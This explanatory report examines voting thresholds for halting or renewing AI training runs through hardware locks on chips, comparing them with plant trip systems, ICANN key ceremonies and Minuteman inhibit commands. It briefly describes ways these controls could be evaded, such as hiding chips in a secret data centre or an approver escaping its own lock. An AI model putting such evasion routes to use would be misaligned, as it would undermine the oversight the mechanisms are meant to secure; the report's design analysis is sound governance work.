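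Requiring more signatures for an extension would make this harder, but would also make it easier to hold the system hostage again. Aarne and Petrie suggested two other defences. One is for chips to prove remotely which ruleset they are running, with a safeguard that prevents owners from reinstalling an earlier one. A government could evade this check by claiming some of its chips had been lost in transit and then using them in a secret data centre. The other defence is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor, which would number every signature and block two conflicting ones for the same period. Aarne and Petrie left the details of that system to further research.

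### Three blocs and three thresholds

The table shows what happens with three blocs if an extension needs one, two or three signatures. In every case, a new ruleset needs all three.

| Signatures needed to extend | Refusals needed to stop the chips | If a bloc that has escaped its lock refuses to sign | Who could secretly extend the old rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Three | Either of the others can extend | Any one bloc |
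| Two | Two | The other two can extend together | Any two blocs |
| Three | One | The others' chips lock down | Nobody, unless all three take part |

If one state's signature is enough to renew the rules, expiry hardly restrains anyone. Suppose China and Europe come to regard an American training run as dangerous. The United States can keep extending the current rules for its own chips, so China and Europe can't stop the run by refusing to sign. They are protected only from what the current rules already prohibit.

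If an extension takes two signatures, China and Europe can stop the American run together, but neither can do so alone. The rule is symmetric because stopping and continuing each take two of the three blocs. With three blocs, Aarne and Petrie's suggestion of a majority would therefore solve the problem of the single veto by removing the asymmetry, at least while the current rules are in force.

They also pointed out that two of the three blocs could collude to make demands of the third, perhaps without sacrificing their own chips. An extension is a signed file, so the United States and China could sign one, install it and withhold it from Europe. European chips would lock down unless Europe obtained a copy that worked on them. If the threshold were one, Europe could always sign its own extension.

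If all three blocs must sign, any one of them can stop the American run by refusing, and none can secretly extend the old rules without the other two. But this is also when an approver that has escaped the lock on its own chips is most dangerous.

How many blocs it takes to restart the chips after a lockdown depends on whether the approvers can extend an expired ruleset. Suppose an extension takes two signatures. If the approvers can extend a ruleset after it expires, two blocs can restart the chips. If they can extend it only before it expires, a restart requires a new ruleset and all three signatures. The agreement would then be an asymmetric quorum, since two blocs could halt the chips and either of them could block a restart.

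### The case for keeping the veto

In a section headed "Embracing Veto Power", Aarne and Petrie gave the opposite argument. They reasoned that AI development could affect everyone and might threaten humanity's survival, so it could be reasonable to require the consent of all major stakeholders. On this view, an approver's power to stop the whole industry is desirable.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledged that some people might welcome the bargaining power created by requiring states to renew permission, because an approver could use it to demand more safety or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits. In a related proposal, each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing power through operating licences. Aarne and Petrie did not expect states to use this veto regularly, but thought it would help states that had fallen behind persuade the leaders to slow down or share technology.

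Whether such a demand is extortion or fair bargaining depends largely on how dangerous one thinks unrestrained development would be. The objection about an approver that has escaped its lock applies either way, because that state could use the veto however good the reasons for creating it. The veto is therefore safest when the approvers have strong reasons to trust one another's locks, but states that distrust each other enough to want a veto may also doubt the locks.

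Aarne and Petrie thought the veto would be more feasible if an agreement could separate chips used for research and development from those used to deploy existing models, particularly in critical systems. If an approver refused to sign, the research chips would stop. The deployment chips would fall back to a baseline ruleset that let them run existing models but not develop new ones. A hospital could continue using its AI system during a dispute over the next training run, so a false halt would do much less harm.

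Petrie and colleagues compared a baseline ruleset to a bill of rights, because it would guarantee owners some uses that no later update could take away. It could permit any computation on a small cluster with limited outside connections and, on larger clusters, specific workloads that authorities had signed as safe. The guarantee has risks, since a model that authorities had approved as safe might later prove dangerous. If engineers found a security flaw in the baseline, they also could not force owners to install a fix.

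It would also be difficult to decide how much the baseline should allow. Petrie and Aarne noted that a generous baseline would limit what governments could control, while a very strict one would be almost the same as having none. Discussing the balance of power, they observed that a state with more computing power could devote more of it to AI research assistants and so improve its algorithms faster. Deployment chips could run some of those assistants unless the baseline also prohibited it.

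### Licences that any one state can grant

Aarne and Petrie also described a rule with the reverse asymmetry, under which an operating licence would be valid if any one of several major states had signed it. A chip would stop only if all of them refused. With the three blocs, the continue threshold is one and the halt threshold is three.

Requiring a licence from only one of the United States, China and Europe is meant to prevent governments from using the chips' locks for political ends. If the United States wanted to shut down a Brazilian company during a trade dispute, the company could continue with a licence from either China or Europe. If all three had to sign, the United States could stop the company's chips on its own.

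The any-one rule offers much less protection against a dangerous training run, because the developer needs only one sympathetic government. If each bloc licensed its own companies, the other two could not stop a run on that bloc's territory. Even if all three agreed to refuse a licence, compliance would be hard to check. A signature proves that a state has issued a licence, but Petrie and Aarne noted that proving a state has not signed one would probably require evidence from every device that holds its private key.

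An agreement could let any one state license ordinary computing but require all of them to approve the largest training runs. Petrie and colleagues described both kinds of licence and suggested that chips could require approval for specific training runs. This would limit the veto to the runs that worry governments most, provided the guarantee processors could reliably distinguish those runs from other computing.

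### What engineers had built by 2026

The voting mechanism was part of the proposal from early on. The *flex HEGs memo* (July 2024) described firmware that several parties would renew through periodic updates. A month later, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) added the three-month interval and the baseline ruleset. It also reported an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. The proof of concept was a starting point for other researchers, and its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements.

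According to Petrie and Aarne, a flexHEG prototype was taking high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use by April 2025. These could help identify what a chip is doing, but they don't show whether several governments can jointly control its permission to run. A 2025 BSides Las Vegas talk, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, reported mixed results from attempts to destroy an older Nvidia chip, a possible response to tampering. Petrie and Aarne thought state attackers could probably break even the best current enclosures.

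Petrie and Aarne outlined a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million. It would produce an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, a trustworthy guarantee processor, a reliable record of the chips' computations and software to check that record against the rules. If engineers could easily add the system to existing hardware, deployment might take two to four years. If chipmakers had to build it into new designs, they estimated that the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace chips without it in frontier AI development. Even if a manufacturer had started in April 2025, this would happen between about the end of 2028 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne had wanted the system to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027.

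A simpler version might be available sooner. Petrie and Aarne suggested that modified firmware could make existing chips require occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. This would probably need substantial help from the chip designers and would rely on the limited security already in the hardware. Intel On Demand, which controls access to chip features through licences, is a commercial precedent for part of the idea. But securing paid features is much easier than enforcing a treaty on governments that physically possess the chips.

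In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the most recent assessment of the technology. Ansari placed flexHEG and hardware off-switches in the category "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The earlier power-measuring device does not contradict this, because it implemented only part of the design. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise concluded that full governance through the chips themselves was not yet available for most hardware.

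Ansari gave a lower rating, "speculative", to schemes in which several parties cryptographically control a training run, and found no prototypes. The unsolved problems included how to choose the signatories, manage their keys and handle a signatory who fails to respond.

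## Shutdown voting in industrial plants and the cost of false halts

The voters in the shutdown systems of chemical plants and nuclear reactors are sensors, and engineers have dealt for decades with sensors that fail silently or raise false alarms. Engineers often install several to measure the same thing, such as the pressure in a pipe, and decide how many must signal danger before the system shuts the plant down.

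Engineers call an automatic shutdown a trip. A trip when there is no danger is a spurious trip, which corresponds to a false halt. If the system does not trip when there is danger, they call it a failure on demand, which corresponds to a missed halt.

### How the sensors vote

In a one-out-of-two (1oo2) arrangement, either of two sensors can trip the plant. In a two-out-of-two (2oo2) arrangement, both must signal danger to trip it. In a two-out-of-three (2oo3) arrangement, any two of the three sensors can trip it. If the sensors were custodians, the first number would be the halt threshold, h.

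The sensors vote only on whether to stop the plant. Rushton explained in *The Selection of Trip System Configuration* that the control device usually latches after a trip, so the plant stays down until an operator restores it.

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives a rule that matches the formula for expiring permits. If any M of N sensors can trip the plant, it keeps running only while at least N − M + 1 sensors are not signaling a trip.

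Ye also gave standard approximations for both kinds of error. Suppose each sensor develops hidden faults at a rate of λ per year, and technicians find and fix them at tests T years apart. A fault can begin at any moment between tests, so it stays hidden for half the interval on average, and the chance that a single sensor is dead when the plant needs it is about λT/2. A 1oo2 system fails only if both sensors are dead at once, and averaging that chance over the interval gives (λT)²/3. A 2oo2 system fails if either sensor is dead, which doubles the single-sensor figure to λT. A 2oo3 system fails if any two sensors are dead. There are three pairs, so the chance is three times that of 1oo2, or (λT)².

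Suppose each sensor gives s false alarms a year and takes R years to repair. With 1oo2, every false alarm trips the plant, so there are 2s false trips a year. With 2oo2, the second sensor must give a false alarm while the first is still under repair, which happens about 2s²R times a year. With 2oo3, any of the three sensors can give the first false alarm and either of the others the second, so there are about 6s²R false trips a year.

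Rushton's worked example has a hidden fault every five years per sensor, a false alarm every two years, monthly tests and repairs that take a week. Those values give the following results:

| Arrangement | Chance of failure on demand | False trips per year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λT/2 = 0.83% | s = 0.5 |
| One out of two | (λT)²/3 = 0.009% | 2s = 1 |
| Two out of two | λT = 1.7% | 2s²R = 0.01 |
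| Two out of three | (λT)² = 0.028% | 6s²R = 0.03 |

Adding a second sensor under 1oo2 makes failure on demand about 90 times rarer but doubles the false trips. *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), a note from the engineering consultancy Kenexis, gives figures for a less reliable device, where the second sensor cut the chance of failure on demand from 3.3% to 0.14% and also doubled the false trips.

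Two-out-of-three voting became common because it is safer than a single sensor and causes fewer false trips. It does not beat 1oo2 on safety or 2oo2 on false trips, as PTQ's *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024) points out, but it comes fairly close to each. It also tolerates one broken sensor. According to GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, if one sensor is stuck in alarm, the other two work as a 1oo2 system, and if one can no longer give an alarm, the other two work as a 2oo2 system. Rushton added that technicians can test one sensor without disarming the system.

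The 2oo3 rule is symmetric, since it takes two sensors' readings either to stop the plant or to keep it running. Engineers can use a symmetric rule because each sensor is fairly reliable. With Rushton's values and a dangerous condition arising once in ten years, 1oo2 is better than 2oo3 only if an accident costs more than about 50,000 times as much as a false trip, ignoring the price of the third sensor.

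### Faults that several sensors share

These approximations assume that sensors fail independently, but one cause can disable several at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. On 22 and 25 February 1983, the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey failed to shut down automatically. It had two trip breakers, either of which could have shut it down, but neither opened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 75* attributed this to excessive wear from improper maintenance of the relays in both breakers. Operators shut the reactor down by hand each time. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, E. P. Epler, a consultant to a federal advisory committee, had warned in 1969 that a common cause could disable a reactor's shutdown system.

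Engineers usually model shared faults with a beta factor, the fraction of a sensor's faults that affect all the sensors at once. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the formulas from the main international standard for safety systems. The term for independent faults is three times as large for two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting as for one-out-of-two (1oo2), but the term for shared faults is the same.

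If one fault in ten is shared, Rushton's values give a failure on demand of about 0.09% for 1oo2, ten times the earlier figure, and 0.11% for 2oo3. The 1oo2 system is then only slightly safer than 2oo3, but it still trips falsely about 13 times as often. Rushton thought that letting any one of three sensors trip the plant was rarely justified when only money was at stake, because shared faults limit how much safety the third sensor adds, and it is another source of false alarms.

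### What false trips cost

In *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* (2012), Quinn, Bockhorst and colleagues counted 383 reactor trips in the United States between January 2007 and July 2012. They found 96 that a better system or procedure might have prevented, and traced 16 of those to the reactor protection systems. In eight of the 16, technicians had put one channel into its tripped state for a test, which left the system unable to tolerate a false alarm, and a component elsewhere then failed.

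A permit scheme would have the same weakness whenever a custodian was absent. Under a four-of-five rule, the run can continue with one signature missing. But if a government falls and nobody can sign for it for a month, any one of the other four custodians can stop the run by withholding its signature.

Quinn and colleagues put the downtime after a reactor trip at about two days. EPRI Journal (2019) estimated that a three-day shutdown for an easy repair costs about $3 million in lost revenue. Returning to 95% power takes longer, about 11 days on average according to NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, which counts justified and false shutdowns together.

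The total loss from false halts can be small. In *Turbine Protection System Performance*, Campbell analysed more than 340 plant-years of nuclear turbine operation from 1978 to 1985. A plant typically lost the equivalent of 12 hours at full power to a false event caused by personnel error, and 32 hours to one caused by a vibration sensor. All of Campbell's causes add up to about 17 hours per plant per year, or 0.2% of the time. Campbell still estimated that eliminating six to eight of those hours would justify spending about $700,000.

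As a rule of thumb, Kenexis' *Calculate nuisance trip rate* recommends designing a system to tolerate one false signal if a false shutdown would cost more than about $500,000. If the $21 billion AI cluster that Abecassis and colleagues projected loses its value evenly over four years, each idle day costs about $14 million, so a false halt would cost $500,000 within an hour. By Kenexis' rule, the halt threshold should be at least two votes.

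False trips can also make a plant less safe. Ye warned that frequent false trips undermine operators' trust in the system, so operators may bypass it, and that each restart gives people another chance to make a mistake. Rushton noted that shutting down and starting up are generally more hazardous than steady running. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, gave the example of an airbag that inflates while someone is driving. Restarting a training run from a checkpoint has no comparable physical hazard, but the loss of trust would carry over, because several false halts would give governments a reason to remove the switch or bypass it.

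### The arithmetic for five custodians

There are no records of governments halting a shared training run, so any figures for custodians are assumptions. Suppose that each of the five custodians judges independently, with a 2% chance per month of calling for a halt when there is no danger and a 60% chance of recognising real danger in time. The 2% covers honest mistakes and technical faults, and halts called to extract a concession would add to it.

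With h = 1, the run avoids a false halt only if none of the five custodians votes to halt, which has a probability of 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the chance of a false halt is 9.6%. With h = 2, one mistaken custodian can't halt the run. The chance that exactly one is mistaken is 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴, or 9.22%, and subtracting it leaves a 0.38% chance of a false halt. With h = 3, two mistaken custodians can't halt the run either. The chance that exactly two are mistaken is 10 × 0.02² × 0.98³, or 0.376%, and subtracting that as well leaves 0.008%.

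The chance of a missed halt, by contrast, rises with h. With h = 1, a halt is missed only if all five custodians overlook the danger, which has a probability of 0.4⁵, or 1.0%. With h = 2, the halt also fails if exactly one custodian recognises the danger, which adds 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴, or 7.7%, for a total of 8.7%. With h = 3, it also fails if exactly two do, which adds 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³, or 23.0%, for a total of 31.7%.

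The loss of running time depends on how long each halt lasts. Suppose it takes three months to get enough governments to agree to resume. With h = 1, training continues for an average of 1/0.096, or 10.4, months before a false halt, so it runs for 10.4 of every 13.4 months, or 78% of the time. With h = 2, false halts come after about 260 months of training on average, and training runs 99% of the time.

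| Halt threshold | False halts per month | Missed halts when danger is real | Share of time running |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 78% |
| h = 2 | 0.38% | 8.7% | 99% |
| h = 3 | 0.008% | 31.7% | Over 99.9% |

A six-month run would have a 45% chance of at least one false halt with h = 1 and about a 2% chance with h = 2.

Rushton chose among trip systems by adding up the expected costs of each and taking the lowest total. We can compare halt thresholds the same way. Suppose there is real danger in one month out of a thousand. In the other 999 months, lowering the halt threshold h from 2 to 1 raises the chance of a false halt by 9.22 percentage points, which adds about 92 false halts. In the one dangerous month, it lowers the chance of a missed halt by 7.68 points, which prevents 0.0768 missed halts on average. Since 92 divided by 0.0768 is about 1,200, a threshold of one is better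 than two only if a missed halt does more than about 1,200 times as much harm as a false one.

Lowering h from 3 to 2 adds only 3.8 false halts over the thousand months and prevents 0.23 missed ones, so it is worthwhile if a missed halt is more than about 16 times as bad as a false one. The best choice between those two ratios is h = 2.

Three idle months of the $21 billion cluster would cost about $1.3 billion. On that figure, h = 2 is better than h = 3 if a missed halt would do more than about $21 billion of damage, the price of the cluster. For h = 1 to be better than h = 2, the damage would have to exceed about $1.6 trillion. People who think a dangerous model could end human civilisation will put the damage far above that, but those who have in mind a model that helps criminals break into banks probably won't.

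The ratios depend on how often danger arises. They fall to about 120 and 1.6 if it arises in one month out of a hundred, and rise to about 12,000 and 160 if it arises in one out of ten thousand. The custodians' skill matters even more. If each recognised real danger 90% of the time instead of 60%, a missed halt would have to be about 200,000 times as harmful as a false one to justify h = 1. The case for letting one government stop the run is therefore strongest when governments are poor at spotting danger, because the others are then likely to miss what one has seen. Plant sensors are much better at detecting danger, which is partly why engineers can require two votes out of three.

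Thresholds can also depend on who the custodians are. In the General Electric reactor design that Idaho National Laboratory analysed, four channels feed two trip systems, and a shutdown needs a signal from at least one channel in each. Engineers call this one-out-of-two-twice. A treaty among four countries in two rival blocs could likewise require one objector from each bloc, so that neither bloc could halt the run alone. On the assumptions above, this rule would cause false halts in 0.16% of months and miss 29% of real dangers, compared with 0.23% and 18% if any two of the four could stop the run.

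### When custodians share their judgment

Five governments would not judge independently. They might all rely on the same evaluation laboratory, read the same intelligence report or take the developer's word for what the model can do. The beta factor gives a rough idea of how this changes the arithmetic. Suppose all five react together one time in ten and judge separately otherwise.

Each threshold then loses part of its protection. With h = 1, missed halts rise from 1.0% to 4.9%, because all five custodians sometimes overlook the same danger, while false halts fall slightly, to 8.8%. exida describes the same effect in 1oo2 systems, where shared faults make failure on demand more likely but reduce false trips. With h = 3, false halts rise from 0.008% to 0.21%, because three custodians can now believe the same misleading report. If the custodians always reacted identically, they would halt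 falsely in 2% of months and miss 40% of dangers at every threshold.

Sharing does not change the cost ratios. When all five react together, the threshold makes no difference, so sharing reduces the benefit and the cost of a lower h by the same fraction.

That holds only if governments share their judgments to the same degree in safe and dangerous months, which may not be true. Lundteigen and Rausand recommended separate common-cause fractions for missed shutdowns and false ones, since a stuck actuator can stop a valve from closing but cannot close it prematurely. Governments might share their blind spots more than their false alarms, for example if the developer shows them all the same reassuring test results while domestic politics causes panics in each country separately. If they respond identically to half of all dangers but raise false alarms independently, the ratio needed to justify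 h = 1 doubles to about 2,400. If they share half their false alarms but detect dangers independently, it falls to about 600.

Rushton described diversity, meaning sensors that measure different variables or the same variable by different methods, as a defence against common-cause failure. The equivalent for custodians would be separate evaluators with their own access to the model. That would probably do more to prevent missed halts than adding a sixth country that reads the same reports.

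People can also fail to act because each expects somebody else to do it. Perez reported that in February 2026 a man fell and got caught in an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, although a few tried to help in other ways. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Anyone present could have stopped it, so the halt threshold was one. Five governments might likewise each wait for another to go first if stopping a training run would anger powerful allies.

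### Missing signatures and the root key ceremony

When permits expire, late signatures can stop a run, just as they can delay a restart. If each of the five custodians signs on time 99% of the time, 95.1% of renewals succeed when all five must sign, and 99.9% succeed when four signatures are enough. With monthly permits, the five-of-five rule would stop the run because of late signatures about once every 20 months, and the four-of-five rule about once every 85 years. With weekly permits, this would happen about once every 20 weeks and once every 20 years, respectively.

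The internet depends on a renewal of this kind. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses, and a security extension called DNSSEC lets computers check that the answers are authentic. The checks trace back to a single master key held by ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system. About every three months, ICANN staff and volunteers from around the world hold a ceremony in a secure facility, where they use the key to produce another three months of signatures. According to ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020), one of its two sites had seven of these volunteers, called trusted community representatives, and a ceremony needed at least three.

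In the terms used for custodians, m is three and n is seven, so blocking a renewal would require five of the seven representatives to stay away. This is the reverse of an asymmetric quorum, and it makes sense because stopping is the dangerous outcome here. ICANN warned that if the signatures ran out, websites and other services could become unreachable around the world.

The fortieth root key signing ceremony was due on 12 February 2020 in El Segundo, California. The day before, staff doing routine maintenance could not open one of the safes because a security mechanism had malfunctioned, according to *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), a notice from IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the key. Davies, who ran the operation, wrote in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) that it was the first ceremony in ten years they had needed to reschedule. A locksmith spent two full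 working days drilling out the lock, according to The Register (2020). On 15 February, Davies announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020) that the safe was open and the ceremony would start at midnight UTC.

The delay of about three days did not affect internet users, because ICANN typically generates signatures one quarter in advance, according to Domain Incite, which covers the domain name industry. Signatures from a February ceremony are for use from April, so ICANN had about seven weeks to open the safe. It could also have moved the ceremony to Virginia, where there is a complete replica of the facility.

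The next ceremony, planned for April, ran into a common-cause failure when the COVID-19 pandemic restricted travel for all seven representatives at once. If each had an independent 10% chance of being absent, fewer than three would turn up about once in 5,700 ceremonies. ICANN had spread them around the world to make collusion harder, which now made it harder to assemble three. Without a ceremony, the checks would have started to fail in July.

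ICANN considered collecting the representatives' credentials in advance or drilling open the deposit boxes that held them. On a mailing list for network operators, Sergey Myasoedov objected that using the credentials without the representatives present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. ICANN went ahead with a version of the plan. According to its *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, the representatives handed over their credentials and took part remotely, while seven people did the work on site. The ceremony was to produce nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would need to meet again in 2020.

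A training agreement could create the same slack by having custodians sign permits early, but this would make halting slower. If custodians sign each permit seven weeks before it takes effect, a government that changes its mind has to wait for the permits it has already signed to run out. ICANN kept its extra signatures in secure storage and released them on the normal schedule. Custodians could likewise deposit signed permits with a trusted keeper, which would release each one on its date unless enough of them objected. Training could then continue despite a late signature or a safe that won't open. However, an objection would work like a stop command, which someone could block or the keeper could ignore.

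### The unilateralist's curse

A custodian who is present, careful and well-meaning can also halt a run that should continue. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations in which any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value to the common good and acts if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, so the member with the highest estimate has probably overestimated the value, and that estimate determines whether the action is taken. The group therefore acts too often, even though no member is selfish or biased.

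In their model, each estimate is the true value plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. Suppose halting the run has a true value of −1, a harm about the size of a typical error. A single custodian would wrongly favour halting 16% of the time. With five custodians, the chance of a halt is 58% if one vote is enough (h = 1), 18% if two are needed (h = 2), and 3% if three are (h = 3). For the nine founders in MacAskill's plan, each able to use a kill switch alone, the chance would be 79%.

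Bostrom and colleagues showed that the unilateralist's curse also arises when any one member can block something that needs everyone's participation. They called this case "formally equivalent" to the original with the sign reversed. If renewing a permit takes all five votes, one member can block it, so making permits expire does not avoid the curse.

Custodians could reduce false halts by sharing their evidence before anyone acts. Each could also require stronger evidence before halting the run alone. A government considering this would take into account that four others have presumably looked at the same run and seen no need to stop. In one version of the model, the best cutoff for acting rises from 0.54 with two members to 1 with four. Custodians could also agree to follow a majority vote, but then a halt would in practice need three of the five, even though the formal threshold is one,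 and they would miss more halts that were needed.

Bostrom and colleagues considered the objection that lone dissenters have often been right, as Daniel Ellsberg may have been when he leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They answered that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the unilateralist's curse could have helped in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. Governments wary of offending one another might be too deferential in the same way, and the curse would then push them toward the right number of halts.

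The main defence of a low threshold is that a halt can be undone, while the harm it prevents may be permanent. Bostrom and colleagues accepted that the curse is milder for reversible actions, although a group still wastes resources on undoing mistakes, and its members may keep reversing each other's actions. The defence is stronger if the run can resume quickly. With h = 1, cutting the restart time from three months to one week raises availability from 78% to about 98%, nearly as high as with h = 2. A false halt of the $21 billion cluster would then cost about $100 million, and h = 1 would be better than h = 2 if a missed halt caused more than about $120 billion of damage, down from $1.6 trillion with the slower restart.

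A quick restart requires a way to proceed when a custodian refuses to agree. Missile crews can override a lone objector, and some emergency pauses in blockchain finance expire automatically. Either method would make false halts less harmful, but a government that was right about the danger would have only that week to convince the others. A quick restart also would not recover any lead already lost to a rival outside the agreement.

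## Launch votes and inhibit commands in Minuteman missile squadrons

The US Air Force's Minuteman squadrons have kept nuclear missiles ready to launch since 1962. One launch center can halt a launch, but the crews at the other centers can then override it and go ahead.

A squadron has fifty missiles, each in its own silo, and five underground launch control centers, each with a crew of two officers. Buried cables link them all, and every point on the network repeats the commands it receives, so a command can get through even if an attack cuts some cables. Any center can monitor and command any of the fifty silos, as Adkins explained in *ICBM Command and Control*. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the early 1970s who later became an expert on nuclear command, had primary responsibility for ten missiles and backup responsibility for the other forty, according to the National Park Service's *Bruce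 Blair*.

To vote for a launch, both officers in a center must turn their switches at the same time. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* notes that at one preserved center the switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. A launch also needs a vote from a second crew, either in another center or on an airborne command post, so it takes at least four people in two places.

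Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* describes two aims the Air Force has for this system. Positive control is the ability to launch when the president orders it, whatever obstacles arise, and nuclear surety is the ability to prevent a launch the president has not ordered. Blocking an authorized launch corresponds to a false halt, and allowing an unauthorized one corresponds to a missed halt. Requiring two crews helps surety because one crew cannot launch alone. Requiring only two of the five helps positive control because the squadron could still launch after an attack destroyed three of its centers.

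### The inhibit command

Inside a launch control center, halting is easier than launching. The launch switch needs a key, which the crew keeps in a container with two locks, one for each officer. The inhibit switch, which sends an order to stop a launch, is on the same panel. The University of Arkansas Press' *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (2016), which covers a center from about 1968, reports that crews normally left the panel's plastic cover open because being able to reach the inhibit switch instantly was a safety requirement.

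Crews also test halting more fully than launching. According to the University of Arkansas Press' *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (2016), they test the inhibit command on every missile each day, using the real code. The daily test of the command that readies a missile for launch uses a substitute code, so the test cannot arm the missile. Positive control is therefore harder to prove in peacetime, and the Nautilus Institute's *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* warns that the military's methods may overstate how reliably its nuclear command system would work in a war.

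The custodians of a training run could copy the daily test. If an idle day costs $14 million, as estimated earlier for a $21 billion cluster, a real five-minute stop would cost about $50,000. Testing only whether the chips acknowledge the command would cost almost nothing.

The rule against a permanent veto goes back to the missile's design. In 1961 a committee chaired by James Fletcher reviewed Minuteman's safety and its flexibility in choosing targets. The Air Force Ballistic Systems Division's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) discusses why anyone might want to stop a squadron that was launching its missiles one after another. The war plan might turn out to be wrong, or the first missile or two might have been launched by accident.

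The committee also found a flaw in the inhibit command that could make launching easier. After an inhibit, a missile did not return to its normal state by itself, and a single launch order from another center could then fire it. The committee wanted the missile to reset automatically after a short delay, but added that the design must "prevent one LCO [launch control officer] from permanently inhibiting launch".

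A training agreement could repeat this mistake if custodians' signatures from before a halt still counted toward a restart. Suppose four of five countries must agree to resume, and three have already signed the next permit when a fourth stops the run. If those three signatures remain valid, the fifth country can restart the run by adding its own. The agreement should cancel outstanding signatures whenever anyone calls a halt.

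### Why one center cannot block a launch for good

In the modern system, a single crew's decision is still not final. Wiese reported that several centers can override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch, and described this as a way of maintaining positive control.

If an inhibit were final, one crew could stop all fifty of its squadron's missiles from launching, because every center can command every silo. The officers might have misread a message or lost their nerve, or they might be working for the enemy. *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage* (Hallsell, 2022) reports that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara authorized a force of 1,000 missiles in the 1960s. At fifty missiles per squadron, that would make twenty squadrons, so one disloyal crew in each could have disabled the whole force. An enemy who had recruited those crews would have had less reason to fear retaliation.

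In the terms used for custodians, n is five and h is one. The published accounts do not give the number of centers needed for an override, but it must be at least two, and it cannot be more than four because only four centers remain. The two thresholds therefore add up to at most five. A halt holds only if they add up to more than n, so a lone inhibit can only delay a launch.

The table shows how much difference the override could make if each crew independently had a 1% chance of wrongly inhibiting an authorized launch. The 1% figure is only illustrative.

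| Centers needed to override an inhibit | Centers that must inhibit to block the launch | Chance of wrongly blocking an authorized launch |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Four | 1 in 20 million |
| Three | Three | 1 in 100,000 |
| Four | Two | 1 in 1,000 |
| No override possible | One | 1 in 20 |

Even the most demanding override would make a wrongly blocked launch about fifty times rarer than a final veto would.

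A crew that objects to a launch can also refuse to vote for it. But since two votes are enough, at least four of the five crews would have to refuse to block the launch, and an airborne crew might still supply a missing vote. An inhibit command, unlike a refusal, lets a single crew interrupt the others.

### Who holds the unlock code

Counting votes cannot show whether the president has ordered a launch. If several crews can overrule a dissenter to carry out an order, something other than the vote has to prevent them from launching without an order.

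For years, little but discipline kept Minuteman crews from launching without authorization. According to Blair (2015), until 1977 the missiles' unlock code was eight zeros, the crews knew it, and the panels in the launch centers were already set to it. That year Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, installed new panels that required crews to enter a code sent with the launch order. The missiles would not respond to a launch command without it. Blair called this the first technical obstacle to an unauthorized launch.

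The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman missile. In response, Blair cited a 1973 technical manual that gives eight zeros as the panel's normal setting, and the launch checklist, which had no step for entering another code. He also quoted the command's own history, according to which it removed the code from the launch centers so that it could then relax the rule that two people must watch each other and let one officer sleep on duty.

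The launch code works like a split key to a training checkpoint, because crews that want to launch lack information they need. Their votes are therefore only part of the continue threshold. A launch requires the code from higher command and votes from two crews, while an inhibit command requires one crew. A training project could likewise require permits from its member governments before its engineers could start a run, and still let any team of engineers pause it.

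### Crews that fail together

The odds in the table depend on the crews acting independently. The Fletcher committee doubted that anyone could assume this about people in similar surroundings, and noted that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts. Missile crews have the same training and would receive the same messages in the same crisis. If one wrongful inhibit in ten came from a cause that affected all five crews, the chance of wrongly blocking a launch would be at least 1 in 1,000, no matter how few centers were needed for an override.

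The committee was also sceptical of very small calculated risks. It thought the chance that engineers had overlooked the worst way the system could fail was much higher than the chance they had calculated for an accidental launch, so their figures had little meaning. The same caution applies to a calculated false-halt rate of 0.008% a month for five governments.

Equipment can fail together too. On 23 October 2010, the five centers of a squadron based in Wyoming lost normal contact with all fifty of their missiles. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a mechanical part had probably failed. The centers' routine queries to the missiles had got out of step and overlapped, jamming the system. The crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the problem. The spokesman said the public was never in danger (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*).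 The fault shows that five voters who share a network can lose it together. Five governments would have the same weakness if their stop commands all travelled through one gateway to a data center.

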